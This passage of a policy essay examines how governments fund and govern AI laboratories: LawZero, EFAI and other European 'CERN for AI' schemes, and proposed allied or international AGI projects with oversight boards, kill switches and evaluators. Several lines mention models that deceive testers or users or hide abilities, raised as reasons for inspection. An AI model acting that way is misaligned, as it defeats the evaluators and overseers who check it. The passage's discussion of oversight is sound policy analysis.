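When LawZero launched, it had no government funder and said it had chosen to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". In early December 2026, LawZero thanked "government partners" on its home page and claimed to be insulated only from "market pressures". The new wording is more accurate, since Canada and Germany, if they pay in full, will have provided about 86 per cent of the funding for which LawZero has disclosed amounts.

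The two governments want more from the project than safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that the funding would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". The industry minister, Mélanie Joly, spoke of jobs and of helping Canadian industries compete. Their German colleague Karsten Wildberger praised the design for having no goals of its own and said that it would strengthen technological sovereignty. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had already named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, in an agreement that also covered commercialisation and economic competitiveness.

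Safety and sovereignty can support each other at first, because a country that can build its own guardrail does not have to trust an American company's description of its product. The two goals conflict when LawZero has something worth sharing. A method for controlling dangerous agents protects Canadians and Germans best if developers in California and China use it too, because a disaster that started there could reach them. But a minister who has promised voters an advantage over foreign competitors may want to keep the method at home, or may press the laboratory to turn it into a product before the tests are finished.

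Having two government funders gives LawZero some protection, since about half of the money would remain if either withdrew. But the protection is limited when both want much the same thing, and a laboratory with 200 salaries to pay would find it hard to refuse even one of them. Musk showed how much power a large donor has when he stopped funding OpenAI during an argument over control.

The main internal safeguard is the board. LawZero appointed Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair in January 2026 (LawZero, 2026). The other members are Bengio, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose and Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila. None of the six directors was a serving government official, and they are prominent enough that people would notice if they resigned in protest. Stefan Löfven, a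 former prime minister of Sweden, was the first member of a separate advisory council.

However, the board and council are responsible for both protecting the mission and overseeing fundraising, so the people who would have to refuse a government's demands also need its money. Only Bengio has the expertise to judge the technical work in detail, and he would be judging his own work. The outside advisers LawZero lists partly make up for this, since they include the head of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The appointments announcement does not specify who could dismiss Bengio, or whether anyone outside the laboratory could stop it from releasing a model.

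Bengio founded Mila, Pisano runs it, and it is LawZero's operating partner. Mila (2025) announced a research centre in September 2025 with Hypertec and 5C, the two companies that will help provide LawZero's computing. This overlap may only reflect how few firms in Montréal can do the work, but taxpayers should be able to see how LawZero chose its suppliers.

At the launch, PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* contrasted LawZero with OpenAI, which had also started as a nonprofit and then changed its form. LawZero has no investors to demand such a change, and it can publish useful research without keeping up with the frontier. Its funders could make it more independent by publishing the grant agreement and promising in it not to delay or restrict safety results for national advantage. LawZero is in the strongest position to ask for this promise before it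 depends on their money.

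## Europe's plans for a public AI laboratory

Canada and Germany funded an existing laboratory. Under other European plans, governments would set up and own a new one, an idea supporters usually call a "CERN for AI".

### What people want to copy from CERN

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Supporters of an AI version want to copy four of its features:

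- **A treaty.** CERN's founding convention binds its member states, so the laboratory does not have to justify its existence at every change of government.
- **Public money.** Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and together contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year.
- **Scientific and political delegates.** Each state may send two people to the governing council, usually an official and a scientist, who share one vote.
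- **Open results.** The convention rules out military work and requires results to be "published or otherwise made generally available".

The last feature is the hardest to transfer. CERN's member states gave up very little by publishing, because no company was trying to find the Higgs boson first and the discovery could not be used to cause harm. A public AI laboratory would have commercial rivals from its first day, and some of its results might be dangerous, for example if they could be used to attack a power grid. Physicists also had to come to CERN because the accelerator was there, whereas AI researchers can rent computing time almost anywhere.

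The phrase "CERN for AI" now covers very different projects. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts among the overlapping and competing proposals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used the comparison with CERN for an international AGI project, while the European Commission has used it for data centres.

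RAND suggests comparing the five concepts using Porter's five forces, a method from business strategy that examines the pressure on an organisation from existing rivals, new entrants, suppliers, customers and substitutes. For a European laboratory, suppliers look like the worst problem, because very few companies make the processors it needs. Substitutes look like the second worst, because a university that wants a capable model to study can already download one from a Chinese company for free. A public laboratory therefore has to offer something else, such as the training data or research that companies neglect.

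### The €30 billion design

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a laboratory big enough to work near the frontier. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, or $11.5–13.4 billion a year at $1.15 to the euro.

If research took about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill, as the estimate for the first half of the year suggests, the company was spending about $26 billion a year on research computing in the third quarter of 2026. The think tank's laboratory would have been a serious project, but even its entire budget, with nothing spent on staff or buildings, would have covered a little under half of that.

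The design has tiers of both membership and security. CERN already has tiered membership, with associate members who pay less and have no vote on its council, but it does not have tiered security. Tiers could let a laboratory admit countries outside the European Union without showing every member its most sensitive work, and let it protect a powerful model more strictly than an ordinary experiment. However, some governments would be paying for research they could not see, which even CERN's smaller members never have to do.

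Tiers also make decisions about what to publish more important. Özcan and colleagues at the think tank have elsewhere proposed graded release based on government safety tests. This would suit a laboratory of this size better than CERN's rule, since CERN's founders did not have to plan for a discovery that would be dangerous to publish. But the governments that own the laboratory would have to accept unwelcome test results after spending €30 billion.

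### Data centres under the same name

In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. According to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*, €20 billion of it would help build four "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. She called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" and said it would let all of Europe's scientists and companies develop very large models.

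Researchers in CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, complained that the Commission's schemes were not like CERN at all, and the details support them. In a European Commission (2025) release, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the gigafactories would enable "AI entrepreneurs to innovate and scale up". Unlike CERN, which has a scientific programme and its own staff to carry it out, a gigafactory has customers, each with a separate project and its own reasons to publish or not.

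The scheme had grown by the time the Commission invited bids on 30 July 2026. Avcioglu (2026), in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion, about two-thirds of the total. Industry would lead the projects, and universities and public authorities could use the machines alongside start-ups and manufacturers.

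This is much closer to Arrow's suggestion that someone should rent researchers the equipment they need. It could be very useful, because the groups that built BLOOM and Apertus depended on public supercomputers. But a country can own a lot of computing power without making it anyone's job to use it for the public.

A second scheme, launched in October 2026, relies on donations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* describes how companies and foundations pledge models, computing time, data or money to European scientists. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI company Mistral were among the first to pledge. Under the same scheme, Mistral and CERN, the physics laboratory, agreed to build what the Commission called the largest foundation model in physics, a general model that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

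### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 seven countries announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which plans to combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a communiqué from the French president's office, names the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, which are working with the European Commission.

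According to the launch text, as reported by the Lebanese news site Libnanews, the founding states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body through which several countries can share digital resources. The consortium will pool the states' computing time and own the laboratory, which will be a nonprofit company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Other states can join later.

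This arrangement makes ownership public, as at CERN, but most of the promised resources are private. The Élysée values the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners are to provide €800 million over five years. The named partners are AMD, an American chip maker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole private pledge to these two companies and puts it at over €800 million.

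The partner companies are contributing computing time and engineering help as well as money. According to Libnanews, the launch text does not give each company's share or say how much cash the laboratory will receive, which it needs to pay its staff. The value of the donated computing also depends on how the partners price it. A processor hour that costs a chip maker very little to provide may look generous when valued at the price customers pay.

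The public contribution is even less certain. The seven governments are studying whether to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. About 11,400 processors running continuously could supply that much, which is roughly a ninth of the capacity of one planned gigafactory. Apertus needed about 6 million hours for its main training run, so the contribution would be enough for about sixteen runs of that size each year.

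At $2 an hour, the five years of computing would be worth about €870 million, but only a little over €200 million of the headline figure remains after subtracting the private pledge. The figure therefore probably excludes most of the public computing hours or values them at a much lower price. If the governments do provide all those hours, the project could be considerably larger than it first appears.

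The laboratory's speed also depends on where the processors are. With all 11,400 in one building, it could repeat the Apertus run in about three weeks. If each of the seven countries supplied an equal share and the laboratory could not connect the sites efficiently, the run would take about five months on one country's machines. Sutskever advised Musk in 2017 that progress came from big experiments done quickly. The governments have not said which sites will take part or how they will divide the hours.

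An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first scientific priorities and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network, Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich and Piotr Sankowski, who runs a Polish AI institute. The scientists and entrepreneurs on the committee all serve in a personal capacity. Scientists will thus have influence at the start, but they will not represent states on the governing body, as CERN's scientific delegates do.

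The private partners will not own the laboratory either, but they could still put pressure on it by delaying next year's contribution, as Musk did to OpenAI. AMD's position is especially strong because a research group that has written its software for one company's chips needs time and money to switch to another's. The laboratory would be best protected from this pressure if the governments guaranteed their own contribution.

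### Open science without a licence

The founders have promised open science. They also hope that researchers will start companies when a result has commercial uses. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* describes the seven countries' project as a way to produce a new generation of European start-ups.

These aims can coexist. A researcher can publish a method and then found a company that knows how to use it better than anyone else, which is the head start Bostrom described. But an investor may ask for exclusive rights to the model or want the paper delayed until the product is ready. Libnanews notes that the launch text sets no licences for publications, models or their weights. Until licences are set, a university outside the project can't know what it will be able to use.

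The Human Genome Project required laboratories to release data within about 24 hours, a rule they could not easily reinterpret. EFAI could adopt a similar rule for ordinary results, such as publication within six months unless an outside panel finds a specific danger. OpenAI's history suggests that a commitment to openness means very little when managers decide what it covers, so the founders would do well to settle the rule before the first spin-off company asks for an exception.

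Safety is a reason for making exceptions, but accounts of the launch barely mention it. Libnanews lists the research priorities as models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. Super Express gives a similar list and adds the aim of technological independence. Neither includes safety among the laboratory's goals. The laboratory's managers have not yet chosen the first programmes, so they could add safety research, but safety does not appear to be why the governments are building the laboratory.

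Scientific research of this kind can still cause harm. A model of the physical world might predict what will happen to a stack of boxes if a robot pulls one out. A system that can make such predictions can also plan better, because it can compare many possible actions before taking one. Better planning is useful in both warehouses and weapons. LawZero wants a world model to estimate the danger of an agent's actions, but a company could use a similar model to make the agent more capable.

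On 1 December, a day before the launch, EU ministers in Brussels called for a global agreement on AI safety. *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, a UA.News article relaying a Politico report, describes a Hungarian proposal to put outside evaluators inside laboratories that develop advanced models. At the same meeting, Karsten Wildberger, the German minister who had praised LawZero's design in September, said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers.

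Von der Leyen had made a similar division in February 2025. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* treats safety as the job of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and computing power as a matter of finding enough capital. This division is harder to maintain in a laboratory than in a government, because the same researchers often have to deal with both. The people who write the safety rules also need to know what the experiments have found.

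### The British laboratory

Britain announced its own state-backed laboratory in March 2026, with £40 million over six years, less than the £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. If a researcher costs £200,000 a year with equipment and overheads, the money will support about 33 people.

| Laboratory | Money | Per year | Anthropic computing that a year's money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
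| Centre for Future Generations design | €30–35 billion over three years | €10–11.7 billion | three and a half to four months |
| EFAI, private pledge only | €800 million over five years | €160 million | less than two days |
| British laboratory | £40 million over six years | £6.7 million | two hours |

The last column uses Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026.

A group of 33 good researchers can still produce an important idea. The British laboratory also has an advantage over the European project because a single government can fund it without negotiating with six others. But its founders can't expect it to end Britain's dependence on American models. At $2 a processor hour, repeating the main training run of Apertus once would cost about £9 million, more than the laboratory's average annual budget.

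### Would it only trail the frontier?

The obvious objection to a public laboratory is that it will spend a lot of money and still end up behind. The figures for EFAI, at least, are discouraging. If the governments provide all the processor hours, the laboratory will have resources worth about $384 million a year, or roughly 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's estimated spending on research computing.

A single large payment would not keep a public laboratory competitive. Suppose the laboratory starts with half of a leading company's budget, and the company doubles its spending every year while the laboratory's budget stays the same. By the third year, the laboratory will have one-eighth as much as the company. The company can fund its increases from sales and new investors. To keep up, the ministers funding the laboratory would have to find more money in their national budgets each year, before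 anyone knew whether the previous year's money had been well spent. The laboratory would also need specialised staff, at salaries that public institutes rarely pay, and enough security to keep rivals from copying its results.

The Commission expects to choose the gigafactories in early 2027. They should be operating within 18 months of signing their contracts, so some may not open until late 2028. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special representative for industrial AI, thinks Europe has only 12 to 18 months to speed up and set its direction. If he is right, the gigafactories could open after that period has ended.

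In UNN's *EU official sounds the alarm over Europe falling behind in AI*, which cites Reuters, Snabe argues that Europe's strength lies in using AI in factories, hospitals and transport, where it has engineering skill and industrial data. He does not conclude that Europe should try to build the biggest model. He wants companies to pool their data under standard contracts that specify who owns the resulting models. This is sensible industrial policy, but privately owned models trained on private data would do little for open science.

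EFAI's founders have a better answer to the objection. They want to fund work that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Arrow expected markets to neglect this kind of research most. A laboratory can look for alternatives to today's language models without building the best one, just as LawZero can find out whether an honest predictor works without beating Anthropic.

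A new method may look promising on a small model and fail on a large one. EFAI could test ideas at the scale of Apertus and then let a company or a larger public project try the best of them. This role would be useful, but more modest than the one in Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, which describes the project as a joint laboratory for frontier models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

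### Would it add another competitor?

A laboratory that did reach the frontier might make disaster more likely by adding another team to the race. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ and enmity both equal to 1, four teams choose a safety level of 0.25 and there is a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Adding a fifth team lowers the safety level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent. To cancel out this effect, the new team would have to reduce enmity among all the teams by a fifth.

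A public laboratory might calm the AI race if it shared its benefits widely and gave other countries a part in its decisions, but the politicians launching EFAI did not sound as if they were trying to do so. At the Paris summit, President Macron said Europeans were convinced they "can win this race" and wanted to. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the next global breakthroughs must happen in Europe, not only be used there.

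EFAI is currently too small to be the fifth team. Mistral is a more likely European contender, and it agreed at the same summit to work with ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, to develop computing capacity for advanced models. EFAI could still affect the race by publishing a discovery that the leading companies are better equipped to exploit. A new learning method that let everyone train models at half the cost would be a great scientific success, but it would also shorten the time available for safety work everywhere.

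Supporters reply that Europe can't rely on the present leaders either. Von der Leyen told the summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. Britain's trouble in getting access to new American models for testing gives this argument some force. The argument justifies having a capable laboratory, but not necessarily using it to race. A laboratory that keeps a skilled team employed and a good model running can insure Europe against being cut off, even if the model is a year or two old.

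### Would inspection be a better use of the money?

If the main danger comes from systems in California and China, Europe might do more for safety by inspecting those systems than by building its own. The Hungarian proposal for outside evaluators would need people who can recognise when a model is deceiving its testers or hiding an ability. Such people are scarce, and those EFAI hires to work on simulation would not be available for inspection.

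Inspectors are also cheap compared with frontier computing. Employing 200 inspectors at €250,000 each would cost €50 million a year, less than a third of what EFAI's private partners have promised annually. But AMD and Schwarz Digits have offered their contribution to a research laboratory, and they might not give as much to a public inspectorate. Cancelling EFAI might therefore free some experts and processor time, but not much cash.

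Funding alone would not be enough, because inspectors also need AI companies' permission, as Britain's testing institute has found. A public laboratory cannot solve that problem, but it can train inspectors on models whose data and inner workings they are free to examine. Inspectors who have watched a model develop during training will probably ask better questions than those who have only prompted a finished one.

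EFAI could therefore help with inspection with a modest share of its resources if its owners planned for it. They could reserve a tenth of the public computing time, or 10 million hours a year, for safety tests and let staff spend part of their time with the government bodies that examine commercial models. The advisory committee will help write the rules for allocating those hours before operations begin, which the organisers expect in the second quarter of 2027.

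## Proposals for a single public AGI project

The European Future AI Initiative can do good science on its budget, but it is very unlikely to build AGI first. Some people want a public project that would build it first, with so much money and hardware that no company could keep up. Like OpenAI, this project would have to decide how much to share with less careful rivals. It would also have the power of one or more governments behind it, so outsiders would have more to fear from its secrets than from OpenAI's.

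### An American programme

The best-known official proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. All twelve members approved the report, whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. They defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a stricter definition than most people use.

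Congress would fund the project, but much of the money would go to companies. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. It also asked for a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, for the equipment AI developers need. If the project and a private company ordered the same processors, the supplier would have to fill the project's order first.

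Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* points out that the commission gave no specific funding plans. The commission's recommendation also leaves open who would run the project, what researchers could publish, and who could use the result.

The commission assumed that there was a race to win. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

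### An allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States build AGI with its allies and the leading Western companies. His argument is based on cost. He assumes that models will keep improving as developers use more computing, and that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. The data centre for it would need tens of millions of processors, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars, so a company that built one would be risking its existence. Belfield accepts that the proposal would be much less attractive if larger training runs stopped producing better models.

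His model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with several allies. Countries that contributed more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending. In the AI project, governments, companies and large investors would share the cost. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

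The partnership would share access to its models without publishing them. People in member countries could use a model over the internet, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies that agreed to guard them. Belfield compares this to a plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. The partnership could also stay ahead of private rivals without banning them. It could buy the newest chips first, perhaps all of them, and resell them after training its own model, so that private developers would always be one generation behind.

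### An international body

Hassabis imagines something closer to a scientific collaboration. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other leading company agreed to one. He said he thought he would, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces his answer. He hoped the world's best minds would take the last steps to AGI together, with philosophers and economists helping to decide what people wanted from it. He did not explain who would pay or make the final decisions, and he admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

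In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and forbid all other work on advanced AI. Outsiders would probably see little of its research, because the consortium would operate under very tight security.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is far more detailed and includes a draft treaty, though Forethought presents it as work in progress. The plan copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that Intelsat is a better guide than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. Intelsat shows that countries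 can build a valuable technology together, but a communications satellite could not have helped one member overpower the others.

Forethought proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, in the hope that China will join later. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other founders would together own 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 per cent, apparently without paying, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

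Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the paying shareholders also covered the free shares, the United States would owe about $580 billion for a run of that size, which is as much as Anthropic would spend on research computing in 22 years at its estimated 2026 rate. Forethought would like the project's runs to be several times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought thinks the resulting lead would justify this, because it would let the project stop for months when it found a problem.

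The American majority would settle ordinary questions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one. This veto matters because the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds, unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52 per cent.

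Major decisions would include releasing the weights, deploying a system, and choosing the goals that developers train into it. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

### Seven tests

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven tests, where 1 is best. He does not rank a project open to the whole world, such as the one Hassabis describes, so the last column is only an estimate.

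| Test | What it asks | Private | National | Allied | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Would people accept it as fair, and would the benefits spread widely? | 3 | 2 | 1 | better than allied |
| Secure | Could it keep out thieves and spies? | 3 | 1 | 2 | worse than allied |
| Safe | Would it wait until tests showed that a system was safe? | 3 | 2 | 1 | uncertain |
| Non-adversarial | Would it avoid a harmful race? | 2 | 3 | 1 | better, if China joined |
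| Peaceful | Would it avoid provoking a war? | 2 | 3 | 1 | better, if China joined |
| Hard to misuse | Would it stop its owners from using AI against people's rights? | 2 | 3 | 1 | uncertain |
| Feasible | Could it actually happen? | 1 | 2 | 3 | worst |

The allied project's ranks add up to 10, and the other two designs get 16 each. The total makes the allied project look better than it is, because it counts feasibility as only one test in seven, even though a project that never starts can't pass the other six.

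The top rank for peace is also doubtful. Belfield argues that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since an American president could hardly keep such a plan secret from so many partners. But the partnership would also keep the best chips from China, and Belfield concedes that the partnership's adversaries could feel threatened. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that advanced AI could find a country's missile submarines and so remove its nuclear deterrent. Other analysts think countermeasures would defeat such a system, but a government that believed its submarines were at risk might still strike early.

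A project that included China would remove much of this fear. Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition of democracies to a project led by the United Nations, which would have to make concessions to authoritarian governments and could deadlock in the Security Council. Forethought's plan would probably do about as well as Belfield's on most criteria. Giving allies binding votes would make the project harder to misuse, but it would also be harder to achieve because the United States would have to agree to be bound by those votes.

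Security gets worse as membership grows. The Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship. However, several other spies were Americans, so a purely national project would not be safe either.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how an American government project could limit the danger, without taking a position on whether anyone should build it. She proposes seven features, based partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not sort the features by how much secrecy they need, but the details of her design suggest the answers in the last column.

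| Feature | How it would work | What would need to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report to leaders at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. | The reports, but not the rules |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval. | Sometimes the reason for a pause |
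| Oversight board | Technical experts with legal powers approve each large training run and each internal use of a new model. | Much of the evidence, but not the members' names or powers |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. | Technical details |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises, including theft of the model and a coup by insiders. | Nearly everything |
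| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping an AI treaty. | Very little |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI systems have and how far they may speed up the work. | Experiments that would help rivals |

The project could publish most of its rules while keeping its models secret. Citizens would know who had the power to stop a training run, and could object if the government changed the rules.

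A separate team to estimate risk is useful because small risks accumulate. If the board accepted a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each of four stages for every model, the total risk over five successive models would be about 18 per cent. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the technical staff to show, before each stage, that the risk is acceptably low. She doubts that anyone can yet do this for systems much more powerful than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to slow down. Politicians who had funded it to win a race might find that hard to accept.

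### What secrecy costs

Strict security would shock most AI researchers. In the government facilities that Belfield describes, staff work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and may need permission to attend a conference abroad. Investigators ask about their finances, drug use and sexual preferences. These precautions make theft harder, but they also keep out critics and stop staff from freely asking outsiders for help.

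In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy corrupts technical programmes so badly that open societies should rarely use it. When engineers in a secret project disagree, neither side can appeal to outside experts, so managers tend to choose whatever suits them or avoids embarrassment. A project that only improves an existing weapon may survive this, but one that attempts a great leap will make several false starts and needs people who can point them out. Secrecy also hides waste and delay from funders, and managers who get away with it carry the habit into their next project.

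Kantrowitz allowed that secrecy can work for a short time, because scientists who grew up in an open society at first keep their good habits when their work becomes secret, especially in an emergency. This could explain the success of the Manhattan Project. However, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She therefore wants the analysts who track China to be independent of the people building AGI, who would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

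Many companies also develop good products in secret, though Kantrowitz could answer that their customers eventually test the result, which might not happen with a secret government system. The US National Security Agency is a better counterexample. It has worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, and it probably discovered an important code-breaking method years before academics published it. The evidence is weak on both sides, because Kantrowitz gave few examples and secret agencies are well placed to hide their failures.

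Whether secrecy keeps a project ahead depends largely on whether the damage it does grows over time. If secrecy gives a project a 12-month lead, but the project loses two months of progress a year to mistakes that outsiders would have caught, it is still six months ahead after three years. If the loss rises to four months in the second year and six in the third, the lead is gone. An AGI project might finish before losing its lead, but Forethought's interim treaty could last until 2045.

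The staff of a secret project might also fail to discover a mistake about safety until after they had deployed the system, which would be a worse problem than lost time.

### Too much power in one place

Whoever controlled the only AGI might be able to ignore courts, voters and other countries. Belfield replies that power is already concentrated, since only four or five giant companies and their partners could work at the frontier in 2024. He would add oversight by Congress and the courts. But his plan could still reduce perhaps four projects to one, and a government that ran the only project would have to regulate itself rather than regulate separate companies from outside.

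Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the oversight board to technical safety, so that the people who can stop a model do not also decide how to use it. This would not limit the president, who would appoint the board's members if the project followed the precedents she cites.

Forethought relies on other governments instead, giving them real influence over a few important decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. To make that influence hard to ignore, Forethought would put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the centres. If technically possible, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

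These protections are stronger than a right to consultation. They would work best before the system was running, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to use them, and the host country might then be able to copy them. The switches could also let each founder threaten the others.

### Earning trust without publishing everything

Outside auditors can check whether a project follows its own rules. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined the public-private effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Inspectors general do similar work inside each department. The Defense Department sends Congress its inspector general's findings twice a year and must publish them within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has enough technical expertise and suggests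 a special inspector for the AGI project. The public version of a report would show whether staff had skipped a test, but might not explain the test's purpose.

Resident evaluators, who work inside a laboratory, can see more than visiting auditors. They can watch a model change during training and hear the arguments over whether to continue. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to accept such evaluators, but a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge. A pledge does not guarantee that the evaluators will see a model before the staff begin using it, or that they can publish a finding the company dislikes. Hungary's similar proposal was still under discussion in early December. A public project could go further by writing the evaluators' access into law and letting another country choose some of them.

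With tiered access, vetted researchers can test the model themselves. They might discover that it deceives users or hides an ability, but they will learn little about how it works if they can only send it questions. The owner can also cut off their access, which is why Britain's testing institute can't count on seeing new American models.

Published safety methods are open to everyone. A university could test one on a fully open model such as Olmo 3, but success there would not prove that the method works on a much more capable system, or that the project uses it. Tools for verifying treaties are especially easy to share, because every country benefits if they work. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic instruments for checking a treaty on nuclear tests, while still competing to build nuclear weapons.

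Outsiders can easily check whether a promise to distribute benefits is kept, because they can count the money. Forethought would give half of the 10 per cent reserved for cooperating countries to each country equally and divide the other half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, Kenya would receive about $600 million, or $11 per Kenyan, while the American share would be worth about $1,500 per American. Kenya would also have promised not to train its own frontier models, so it would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped.
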